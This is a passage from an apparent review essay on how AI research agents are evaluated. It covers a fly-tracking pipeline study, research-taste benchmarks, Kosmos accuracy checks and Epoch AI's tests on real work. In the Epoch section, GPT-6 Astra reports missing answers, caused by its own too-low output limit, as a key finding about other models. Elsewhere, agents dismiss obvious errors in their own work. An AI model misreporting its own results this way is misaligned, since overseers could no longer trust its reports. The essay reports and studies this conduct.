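Horstmann and colleagues tested four combinations of model and scaffold on separate stages, and the agents did well on most stages. None passed body tracking, which requires keeping track of flies that block one another from view, and only one ever passed gait segmentation.

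Neither Claude Code nor Codex passed the final comparison in any trial of the whole project. They did no better in three more trials each, when they received only the raw data and the scientific goal (0.47 for Claude Code and 0.23 for Codex). In those trials, the agents merged stages or replaced them with cruder versions. But having the full list of stages didn't improve their results, so dividing up the project wasn't the main difficulty. Over all 12 trials, they detected only 1 of 48 real effects.

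Separate tests of all seven stages would have predicted that the whole project would fail. The completion rate can't be higher than the success rate of the weakest stage, and the success rate for body tracking was zero. The more important result is that, in the whole project, the agents did worse even on stages they could do separately.

### Worse work on the same stages

Horstmann and colleagues scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification independently of the earlier stages. For example, they could run an agent's keypoint software on fresh test videos, where the agent's poor body tracking couldn't affect the result. Performance on all three still fell when they were part of the whole project, so errors carried forward from earlier stages can't explain the drop. Claude Code's average score for registration barely changed, but the agent fully passed two of three trials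 when registration was a separate task and none when it was part of the whole project.

Carelessness explains part of the decline. In the whole-project trials, nearly half of the keypoint and walking models didn't follow the required interface, so the testers couldn't run them. This didn't happen when the agents worked on one stage at a time, even though the instructions were the same. Codex's published averages and standard deviations imply that two of its three trials scored zero on each of these stages (assuming that scores can't be negative). Its other walking classifier scored about 3.4, far above Codex's average for that stage alone. So files in the wrong format, rather than bad science, may explain much of the decline. A colleague could probably correct such a file in minutes, but an agent working alone has to notice the problem itself.

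The agents also put less effort into each stage. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer rounds. Codex left out data augmentation, a standard way of getting more from limited training data, though it had used it every time it did the stage alone. The walking classifiers no longer used information about how a fly's movements changed over short periods. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to the agents' difficulty in managing long tasks and finding the relevant instructions in a long text. Whatever the cause, a system can do better on a stage tested alone than on the same stage in the middle of a project.

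On four occasions, an agent stopped training a model because it mistook the combined working time of all the processors for elapsed time, and so thought the program had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Short tasks rarely require an agent to decide whether to stop a training run because of how long it has taken.

### Supplying correct inputs

To find out where the project went wrong, Horstmann and colleagues took the software that the agents had written in the whole-project trials and replaced some of its inputs with correct ones, known as gold inputs. In one version they supplied only the correct body tracking, and in the other, correct outputs from every stage before the final comparison.

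| Inputs to the final comparison | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own work throughout | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct body tracking, then the agent's own work | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Correct outputs from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Final stage tested alone | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Giving the agents correct body tracking made almost no difference, and every trial still failed. The agents couldn't track the flies, but at least one later stage must also have gone badly enough to ruin the result. With correct outputs from all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed two of three trials and Codex passed one.

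The results make it possible to split the loss at the final stage into two parts:

$$S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{whole}} = (S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{gold}}) + (S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{whole}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from writing worse software for the final stage during a long project, and the second is the loss from giving that software bad inputs. Claude Code lost 0.53 in total, about 0.47 from the inputs and 0.07 from the software. Codex lost 0.53 from the inputs, but its software for the final stage was apparently 0.10 better than when it did the stage alone. With only three trials, neither software difference means much.

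Bad inputs therefore account for nearly all of the loss at the final stage. The inputs were bad partly because the agents had done earlier stages worse than when they did them separately, so the loss isn't just an accumulation of small errors from agents doing each stage as well as they could. Supplying gold inputs removes the errors from stages the agents could never do and, at the same time, the errors from stages they could do but did badly this time.

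The test also can't show which stage between body tracking and the final comparison harmed the result most, because the testers supplied gold inputs at only two points. It covers one pipeline, and the scientists had already chosen the question, run the experiment on the flies and designed the analysis. Horstmann and colleagues expect similar results in other long projects that need precise work on large datasets, but nobody has tested that yet.

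### Projects that go better than their parts

So far, whole projects have been harder than results on their separate stages suggested, but Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of the opposite in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They wrote 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and grouped them into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction, chosen because scientists meet them in real projects. They then had several models work on eight projects that draw on those scenarios.

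In each project, the model repeatedly proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a simulation or similar program evaluates them. A selection rule keeps the promising ones, and the model uses them to make new proposals.

In one project, the models had to search 1.37 million transition metal complexes (molecules with a metal atom at the centre) for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of including it. Yet no model did well on questions about the properties of such complexes. Song and colleagues conclude that precise knowledge of how structure affects properties isn't essential, and that recognising which direction to search in and exploring widely enough for lucky finds may matter more.

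The questions may have been a poor match for the project. They asked about properties such as the charge on the metal atom, while the search was for a different property, and the two most relevant scenarios had only 18 questions between them. A model could do badly on those questions and still choose promising complexes to try. But this is also a reason to distrust stage tests, because experts can be wrong about which skills a project needs, and the arithmetic at the start applies only if every step is necessary.

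In planning chemical syntheses, by contrast, GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients but struggled to produce valid routes with several steps. No model beat the traditional software, and the best model was GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and lacks its extended reasoning. The newer models could write the standard text notation for molecules well enough in other contexts but often made errors in it when planning a whole route, much as the fly agents made formatting errors only in the whole project.

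In other projects, question scores predicted results better. The strongest models did well on algebra questions and at finding equations that fit data, and most did badly on questions about quantum and condensed matter physics and on a related physics project. Song and colleagues conclude that question scores only partly predict success in projects, but don't estimate how well. All the projects used the same search method and style of prompt, so a different method could change which model does best.

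### Feedback and second attempts

Repeated attempts can make up for unreliable steps if the system can tell when it has failed. In the earlier ten-step project, each step had a 70% chance of success. If the system can retry a failed step once, its chance of completing that step rises to $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$, and its chance of finishing the project rises from 3% to $0.91^{10} \approx 39\%$. Allowing a third attempt at each step raises the chance of finishing to 76%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the system always recognises a failure.

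A search can compensate even more, because only one proposal has to succeed. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being good enough and the simulation reliably identifies the good ones, 50 independent proposals will include at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

In practice the models also learn from the results, so later proposals should be better than earlier ones. This is probably why low question scores did so little harm in the search for metal complexes, where a wrong guess used up one simulation and the model could then try another.

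In the fly study, agents improved their work more reliably when they had such feedback. For keypoint tracking, they had labelled data and a clear measure of error. In all 11 trials in which they made more than one version, the final version was better than the first, and in nine it was the best they had made. For body tracking, they had no labels and had to judge the results themselves. Six of the eight comparable trials ended with a version worse than an earlier one, and four with a version worse than the first. The agents looked at images of their results, but they often overlooked obvious errors or dismissed them as harmless.

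Systems could also retry in AstaBench's tasks. The logs of Qiushi's 40 runs include 184 entries for repairs, so its item pass rate of 82% includes many second attempts. A system gets clear feedback when a program crashes, but none when it forgets to repeat an experiment.

Much research is more like body tracking than like the search for metal complexes. The ecologist had no simulation that could show her the four-day gap was mostly due to warmth. She could have repeated her first analysis fifty times and got the same wrong answer each time. Feedback helps only if it would reveal the mistake, and arranging such feedback is often the difficult part of the project.

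### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers have looked at each piece of this question, but mostly with different systems and different projects. To settle it, they would need to test the same systems on the same projects under three conditions:

1. The system does each stage separately, with gold inputs.
2. The system does the whole project using only its own work.
3. The system does the whole project, but at one join between stages the testers replace its work with gold inputs and let it continue. They repeat this for every join.

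In the fly study, Horstmann and colleagues supplied gold inputs at only two points, so the two kinds of loss can be separated only at the final stage. Supplying gold inputs between all the stages would make this possible at the other stages too. If a system with gold inputs does worse on a stage in the middle of a project than on that stage alone, the cause is the length of the project. If it does well with gold inputs but badly with its own, the cause is errors from earlier stages.

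The system should also be free to keep working after the testers replace its inputs. Horstmann and colleagues put gold inputs into finished software, which shows whether the software works but not what the agent would have done next. An agent that receives good data halfway through might notice flaws in its earlier work and correct them. Planting errors between some stages would be useful for the same reason, because it would show whether the system notices them.

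The experiment would need about 130 projects in each condition, many more than 40, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a completion rate of 8% from one of 20%. A seven-stage project has six joins, so running each project once in full and once more for each join would take about 900 runs. At Qiushi's cost of $15 per run, that is around $14,000, plus the cost of running the separate stages. Getting experts to produce correct outputs for every join would probably cost far more.

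If the separate stage scores, combined with the measured effect of bad inputs, accurately predicted the completion rate on new projects, testers could run only stage tests and calculate the completion rate from them. If systems consistently did worse on the same stages within a project, or better because they could use feedback, testers would also have to run whole projects to calibrate the stage tests.

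Gold inputs are also possible only where experts can agree on a correct output. Two good analysts might divide the fly project differently, and correct outputs from one version might not fit the other. The start of the research cycle has no gold input, because nobody has an answer key for which problem to study.

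## Whether the choice of problem can be tested on its own

Without an answer key, a tester who wants to score problem choice has to say what makes one problem better than another. Scientists don't often discuss this explicitly, but a few have written down how they choose problems, mostly as advice to students.

### What choosing a problem involves

Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, compares problems by feasibility and interest. Feasibility is roughly how long the project would take given the researcher's skills and equipment, and interest is how much it would add to verifiable knowledge. If one problem beats another on both, the researcher can cross out the worse one. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, on which a more interesting problem is always harder.

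Suppose the ecologist is considering three questions for the spring. Studying how lamps affect flowering would take her four months. How they affect leaf fall is about as interesting, but studying it would take two years because nobody has kept records, so she can cross it out. Studying whether lamps change which insects visit the flowers would take three years, but it might teach botanists much more, so she keeps it on the list.

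This method can't be used to choose between the flowering and the insects, because the best choice depends on the researcher. Alon thinks a new graduate student needs an easy problem with quick results, while someone starting a laboratory may want a hard one that divides into many smaller projects. Interest is also partly personal, and Alon suggests that scientists ask themselves which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. Two good researchers could therefore rank the same list differently without either being wrong, which is a difficulty for a test with one right answer.

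Alon doesn't let new students and postdocs commit to a problem in their first three months. The bioengineer Michael Fischbach, who wrote about problem choice in *Cell* in 2024, also wants students to spend months choosing a problem. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he warns them not to choose a problem because it is easy or join a trend too late, and tells them to get comfortable with risk, since nothing worth doing is sure to succeed.

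Both also expect the plan to change. In Alon's account, researchers typically set out from a question towards an answer, get lost, and come across a new problem that may be better than the original. A test that measures only the initial choice of problem would miss this change.

### The art students

This advice comes from experienced scientists, but it doesn't show that people who choose problems carefully discover more. A study of artists comes closer to showing that. In *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, Sawyer describes how the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought 31 art students into a studio in 1964, one at a time. Each student had an hour to choose from 27 objects, such as a gearshift and a glass prism, arrange them and draw a still life.

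About half the students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent the rest of the hour drawing it. The others kept picking up objects, rearranging them and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Art critics found the second group's drawings more original. The researchers interviewed 27 of the students five years after they graduated, and those who had explored more were far more successful as artists. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether.

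Retellings of the study disagree on details. HKU's *Problem finding in art* says that the researchers traced all 31 students and that Moore replicated the findings in 1985 with middle-school writers. edCircuit describes another follow-up, eleven years after the first, that found the same pattern.

The sample was small, and exploring may have been a sign of talent or commitment rather than a cause of success. Drawings, unlike research findings, also don't have to be true. But the design would suit research tests well. The psychologists supplied the materials and left the problem open, the judges rated finished work without knowing whose it was, and the follow-up compared those ratings with careers that took years to develop.

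### Who supplies the problem in end-to-end tests

Few AI tests leave the problem open like this, even when their builders call them end-to-end. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives the system the question from a published study and requires it to rediscover the main finding without seeing the methods or conclusions. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) also builds its tasks from papers and hides the target. MLE-bench, an older test of machine learning engineering, takes its problems from competitions on the website Kaggle.

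| Test | Who supplies the problem | Who supplies the hypothesis | Who supplies the measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's end-to-end tasks in AstaBench | Testers | Testers, in the published example | Testers (a rubric for each task) |
| *FIRE-Bench* | A published study | System | The study's main finding |
| *ResearchClawBench* | A published paper | System | The paper's hidden target |
| MLE-bench | A Kaggle competition | System | The competition's score |
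| TasteVal | Testers | System | Testers (a numerical score) |
| Shadow evaluations | Authors of an unpublished paper | System | The same authors' judgement |
| The AI Scientist's workshop papers | System, within the workshop's theme | System | Peer reviewers |

Only The AI Scientist proposed its own problems, and people still picked which ideas to pursue. Li and colleagues, who built Qiushi Engine, say end-to-end discovery begins when the agent interprets a research question. By that definition, a system can do end-to-end research without choosing a question.

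*InquiTree* (2026) argues that tests with a preset goal treat the agent as a technician rather than an investigator. According to *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a fixed answer key measures "recovery rather than discovery", because it can't easily credit a well-supported claim that the original study never made.

There is little practical experience to fill the gap. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment from early 2026 in which the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

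*rTaste*, a direct test of research choices, came out in October 2026, and two more followed in November. The three tests differ most in their criteria for a good choice.

### Agreement with experts

One option is to check whether a system picks what an expert would pick. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 pairs of possible next steps for the projects in 19 recent machine learning papers. One step in each pair came from the paper's own suggestions for future work, and the other came from a similar paper. For instance, one project had trained an AI system to search biomedical papers. Its paper suggested giving the system tools that scientists use, such as following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve and redirect the system's decisions.

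The test presented every pair to each of eight models in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, are now about a year old.

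Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, and 61% of their definite answers matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra don't compare this with the models' results, because each person saw a pair in only one order. But a rough comparison is possible, since a model that changes its answer must have picked the authors' direction exactly once. For Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with the authors most, the share of single answers that matched was

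$$67.5\% + \frac{17.5\%}{2} \approx 76\%$$

In 64 of the 80 pairs, the text of the authors' suggestion was more similar to the project description than the other suggestion was. A program that always picked the more similar text would agree with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models, without judging the research. So Gemini 3 Pro's result doesn't mean that it has better taste than the ten people, even apart from the different sets of questions.

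Scoring by agreement also penalises a system that has a better idea than the authors. In 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other direction. The models may share a bias or may have noticed something the authors missed, and the score doesn't show which. Trehan and Chopra therefore report "alignment" with the authors instead of accuracy. A panel of experts would depend less on one team's preferences, but it would probably still favour problems that most of its members already found promising.

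Replacing the experts with a model judge is cheaper but adds another source of error. Kanke cites work by Chen and colleagues in which model judges only partly reproduced experts' preferences between ideas, and work by Baig and colleagues in which model judges did little better than chance. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty when they write reviews, compared with expert reviewers. A judge with this bias would be especially bad at recognising an unusual problem worth studying.

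### Resemblance to later papers

Testers can look at what a field went on to publish instead of asking experts what they would choose. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from it, then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

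A model judge compares five parts of each idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The idea score is the weighted share of these parts, across the human papers, that at least one proposal matches. Rarer matches count for more, with the weight of part $i$ given by

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. A part that half of them share has a weight of 1, and a part that one in 16 share has a weight of 4.

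The team scored the human papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the models reached 18% of that baseline for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Zhong, Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in turning a direction into a concrete approach, not in finding the direction.

However, the idea score mostly measures the approach and the plan. Among the human papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper, 4% share an approach and 7% share a plan. The formula turns these into weights of 1.8, 4.6 and 3.8. The problem makes up only about 16% of the total weight, while the approach and plan together make up about 73%.

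The team also published results on the problem alone for two of the models. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the problems of 7% to 12% of the later papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched only 1% to 2%, far below the human level of 28%. So it isn't clear that models are good at finding problems. The evidence that they find the right directions comes from much broader labels, such as the task a paper works on. The number of proposals may explain part of the gap, since each model had 300 to match against thousands of papers, but larger sets raised the scores only slightly in the team's tests.

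Eleven reviewers then rated 96 proposals and 96 of the later papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals were the most like the human papers, had the lowest overall rating, at 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas but had the highest rating of the models, at 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. These ratings are uncertain because there were only 16 proposals per model, but they make similarity to the human papers hard to trust as a measure of taste.

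The reviews also showed that proposals unlike anything published were not, on average, good ideas that the field had overlooked. Their expected success was 26 points lower than that of papers, compared with 15 points lower for proposals that matched a paper. But an average can hide a few excellent proposals, the ones a test of discovery most needs to find. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and took it for a human paper.

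What a field publishes also depends on what its researchers can get funded. A senior postdoc quoted in *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research* describes interesting projects that reviewers reject as "not en vogue". A system would get no credit for proposing one of these projects but would score well for proposing fashionable ones.

### Citations

Some researchers have used how quickly papers gather citations to measure taste. This distinguishes among the problems a field took up, whereas resemblance gives equal credit for matching an important paper and a trivial one. But Trehan and Chopra point out that citations reflect the authors' visibility and networks, their laboratory's visibility and the journal's prestige more than the quality of the research. Citations also take years to accumulate, and by then the papers may be in newer models' training data.

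Citations also favour crowded fields. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* notes that it is easier to be first to a result in a small niche, but that fewer peers are there to recognise the achievement. An excellent problem that only twenty people work on will therefore look worse by citation count than a mediocre one that interests thousands.

### Results once someone carries out the idea

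A tester can apply all of these criteria without anyone doing the proposed research. Early studies of AI-generated ideas also rated the ideas before anyone had carried them out, and those ratings predicted the results poorly.

Reviewers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* judged a model's ideas more novel than those of experts in natural language processing. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. Nineteen were randomly assigned an idea from a human expert, and 24 an idea from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers assessed without knowing where the ideas had come from.

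| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also had lower final scores, but the differences weren't statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged. So the study shows that the model's apparent lead before execution was misleading, but not that the human ideas were better. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards, and for the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

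Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once there were results, reviewers considered whether the method had helped, how much computing it needed and whether it beat strong alternatives.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas explain little of the drop. The researchers given the model's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the other group), but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. Six of the model's ideas originally included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

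This mostly tested methods, because the topics were fixed in advance and all the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model. A project could fail because it used a bad method on a good problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Trying out ideas has since become much easier, at least when the experiments are small. Si and colleagues used people because they considered the agents of the time too unreliable. By October 2026, Kanke could use two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to run 415 small experiments. The models delivered results for 412, and the median implementation took 12 minutes.

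### Running the experiments that ranked last

The 415 experiments came from six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Kanke gave them seven natural language processing papers from August and September 2026, without suggesting what to study next. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would produce a stated result, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. It did this once alone and once as a team of copies of itself. Another model then ran every experiment, and three models judged the results. Because even the experiments ranked last were run, the results show what a researcher would have missed by following the ranking. The other tests can't show this.

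The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Two thirds of all the experiments built on the original paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all started with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

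The models were worse at choosing among their own proposals. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment they had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). The models tended to write their most obvious experiments first and then rank their proposals in roughly the order they had written them.

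Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't):

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The models' forecasts scored 0.192, where lower is better. Always predicting the average rate from the other papers scored 0.240, so the forecasts had some predictive value. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well, so the proposing model's own reading and searching didn't measurably improve its forecasts.

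The number of experiments makes these results look like stronger evidence than they are. All three judges were models, two of them were also tested, and no human researchers did the task. The models also knew that every experiment would be run, so their rankings had no consequences. They might have ranked more carefully with a limited budget.

Judging choices by results can also reward caution. The predicted result occurred for 47% of the models' first choices but only 29% of their last choices, so the models leaned towards experiments that were likely to work. The judges also ranked experiments higher when the prediction came true, mostly because the evidence was clearer. Fischbach wants his students to take risks, so they would do badly on a test that only counted successes. It is fairer to judge an experiment by what was learned from it. When a sound experiment didn't produce the predicted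 result, the evidence was still informative half the time.

An unpopular problem has a better chance when judged by results than by any of the other three criteria, because it doesn't need to appeal to anyone before the work starts. But somebody still has to recognise the value of the finding, and Kanke's judges tended to rank obvious experiments higher. Small experiments also can't show the full value of a problem that needs three years of work, like the one about lamps and insects.

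### Comparing choosers on the same material

To test how well systems choose problems, testers could combine the art study with *rTaste*. They would give systems and human researchers the same papers, data and budget, and let them choose what to work on. Each would list several problems and commit to a ranking. Independent teams would then work on the favourites, the rejects and a random selection, and experts who didn't know who had proposed each problem would judge the results. If a system's favourites did no better than its rejects, it would have shown no skill at choosing, however good its list was.

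Kanke suggests a version in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can change the division after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison. This would make the ranking matter and also test whether the agent switches when a better problem turns up. But judging by the spread of the *rTaste* results, the study would need at least 50 papers, instead of seven, to reliably detect an advantage of five percentage points over choosing the experiment written first.

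In Alon's account, a problem's feasibility depends on who works on it, so a test that gave all the work to independent teams would still miss part of what makes a choice good. A system that can run a thousand simulations overnight should probably choose different problems from an ecologist with 200 light meters. Testers could therefore have both the chooser and an independent team work on some of the same problems. If the results ranked in about the same order for both, testers could test problem choice separately from the rest of research. If the order changed a lot, they would have to judge a system's choices by the projects it can carry out itself.

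## Whether judgement of a result's significance is captured

After doing the work, a researcher has to judge how significant the result is. "Significant" can mean that chance alone is unlikely to have produced the result, that it answers the question, or that it matters to the field because it changes what other people believe or do. A result can have any one of these qualities without the others.

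### A secure gap of four days

Suppose the tree register covers thousands of cherry trees. The ecologist can then be confident in her first result, that the trees near lamps flower four days earlier. But it doesn't answer her question, because warm streets could produce the same difference.

An analysis test could easily miss this. A system might receive the flowering dates and lamp distances with the question, "Do trees near lamps flower significantly earlier?" If it runs the right statistical test and answers "yes, by four days", it gets full marks, whether lamps or warmth caused the gap and whether or not anybody has a reason to care about four days.

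With temperatures included, the gap is one day, give or take two. This result addresses the question, but it isn't secure, since the true effect could be zero. It might still matter, because it rules out a shift of several weeks, which may be all the parks department wanted to know.

More data can also make a result secure without making it important. Statisticians often divide an estimated difference $d$ by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of independent observations $n$ grows:

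$$z = \frac{d}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above about 2. The ecologist's margin of two days corresponds to a standard error of about one day, so her $z$ is 1. With 25 times as many trees, the standard error would be 0.2 days, and even a gap of half a day would have a $z$ of 2.5. That gap would be statistically significant and would answer her question, but a city probably wouldn't change its lamps because of it.

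### The expert check of Kosmos

Kosmos is a system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and for up to 12 hours it alternates between analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. It then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The experts marked a statement as supported if their own analysis reproduced it or they found support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

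| Kind of statement | Accurate (counts worked out from the published percentages) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting the two together) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy rate could be from about 36% to 77%. But if Kosmos were equally accurate at data analysis and synthesis, a gap this large would appear only about one time in 50. The actual probability is a bit higher because statements from the same report aren't independent.

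One run shows that an analysis can be sound and still not answer the question. Kosmos analysed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, including mice that had been in a cooled state that protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones, partly because the amounts of finished blocks and raw materials didn't rise together. But the conclusion was about rates of production, and the data recorded amounts at only one moment. Mitchener and colleagues say the conclusion therefore can't be considered definitive.

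The Kosmos team thinks the synthesis statements did badly because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They know the system well, so this is a plausible guess, but the check can't confirm it, because the experts judged whether statements were true, and a trivial statement can be true. They also acknowledge that the check doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to interesting insights.

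The study comes closest to measuring importance in a separate exercise, where academic groups estimated how many valuable findings Kosmos had made after 5, 10 and 20 cycles of work. Their estimates grew with the length of the run. However, these groups were the team's collaborators, so it would be good for independent judges to repeat the exercise. Somebody also has to pick out the valuable findings from each report. An average report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, and at 79.4% accuracy about five of every 25 would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tell which claims are accurate, new and significant.

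### Well-supported claims of little value

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, scored evidence and value separately. They took 40 data analysis tasks from existing benchmarks and removed the questions and answers. An agent had only the data, short descriptions of the variables and up to 40 code runs to find something worth claiming. A model judge then gave each claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the analysis supported it and one for how much understanding it added beyond a routine first look at the data.

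In one set of results, a plain coding agent averaged 4.27 for support and 2.51 for value. Chen and colleagues describe a tension between the two, because a more interesting claim usually needs stronger evidence. The ecologist's first analysis supports the claim "trees near lamps flower earlier" well. The claim "lamps make trees flower earlier" would be more valuable, but that analysis does not establish it. An agent that only describes the data will usually be right but will discover little.

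These scores come from a single judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "value" means adding something beyond basic statistics. That is a much lower standard than mattering to a field, so the plain agent's low score is a bad sign. But part of its weakness probably comes from its scaffold. The team's own system used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, and also kept a record of competing hypotheses and gaps in the evidence. The judge preferred its claims to the closest rival's in 31 of the 40 tasks.

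The small experiments in *rTaste* also show that sound work may fail to answer a question. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but Kanke reports that the reviewing models found the evidence informative in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments and 74% of Sol's. A test that scored only soundness would have rated the two models about equal.

A result can also miss a preset threshold and still support the hypothesis. Four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. Three predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and met that target. The fourth predicted at least 8 points and fell short. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but an automatic scorer that only checked the target would have recorded the fourth as a failure.

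### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

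In one mistake from that round, GPT-6 Astra reported an accurate result that didn't answer the question. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The percentage would have earned full marks as the answer to a test item, but it measured the effect of Astra's own setting. Anyone who had asked why the answers were missing could have found that out.

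The models also had trouble deciding what to leave out. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model included too much information for the chart to communicate well. The Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Hughes and Alexander (2026) found something similar in February with 40 whole data science projects. Most recent models did well on the structured tasks, but models differed considerably on tasks that needed judgement.

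The November round covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

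That preference is a problem for any system that has to judge its own results. A model that can't identify why an employee's draft is better than its own is unlikely to find the improvement by revising. The agents in the fly study similarly missed obvious errors in their own tracking. However, a model might be better at judging other people's work than its own, since a bias towards its own output is different from a general inability to recognise good research.

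The averages don't measure significance, because they cover several kinds of work, including graphic design. The evidence about key findings comes from what the graders saw in the output. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, which makes the absence of passes a little less surprising. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is probably more informative, because it shows that models with similar scores can differ greatly in the quality of their real work.

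### Judging finished papers and judging in advance

Other researchers test judgement directly by asking models to predict which research will prove valuable. These tests differ in what the judge already knows. Before the ecologist did the tree study, a judge would have had to guess whether lamps affected flowering at all. A judge who reads the finished paper knows what the ecologist found and only has to guess how botanists will react.

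Reviewers can rate an idea very differently once they see its results. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out a model's ideas, the ratings fell. So a model that ranks finished papers well might still be bad at deciding which experiments to run.

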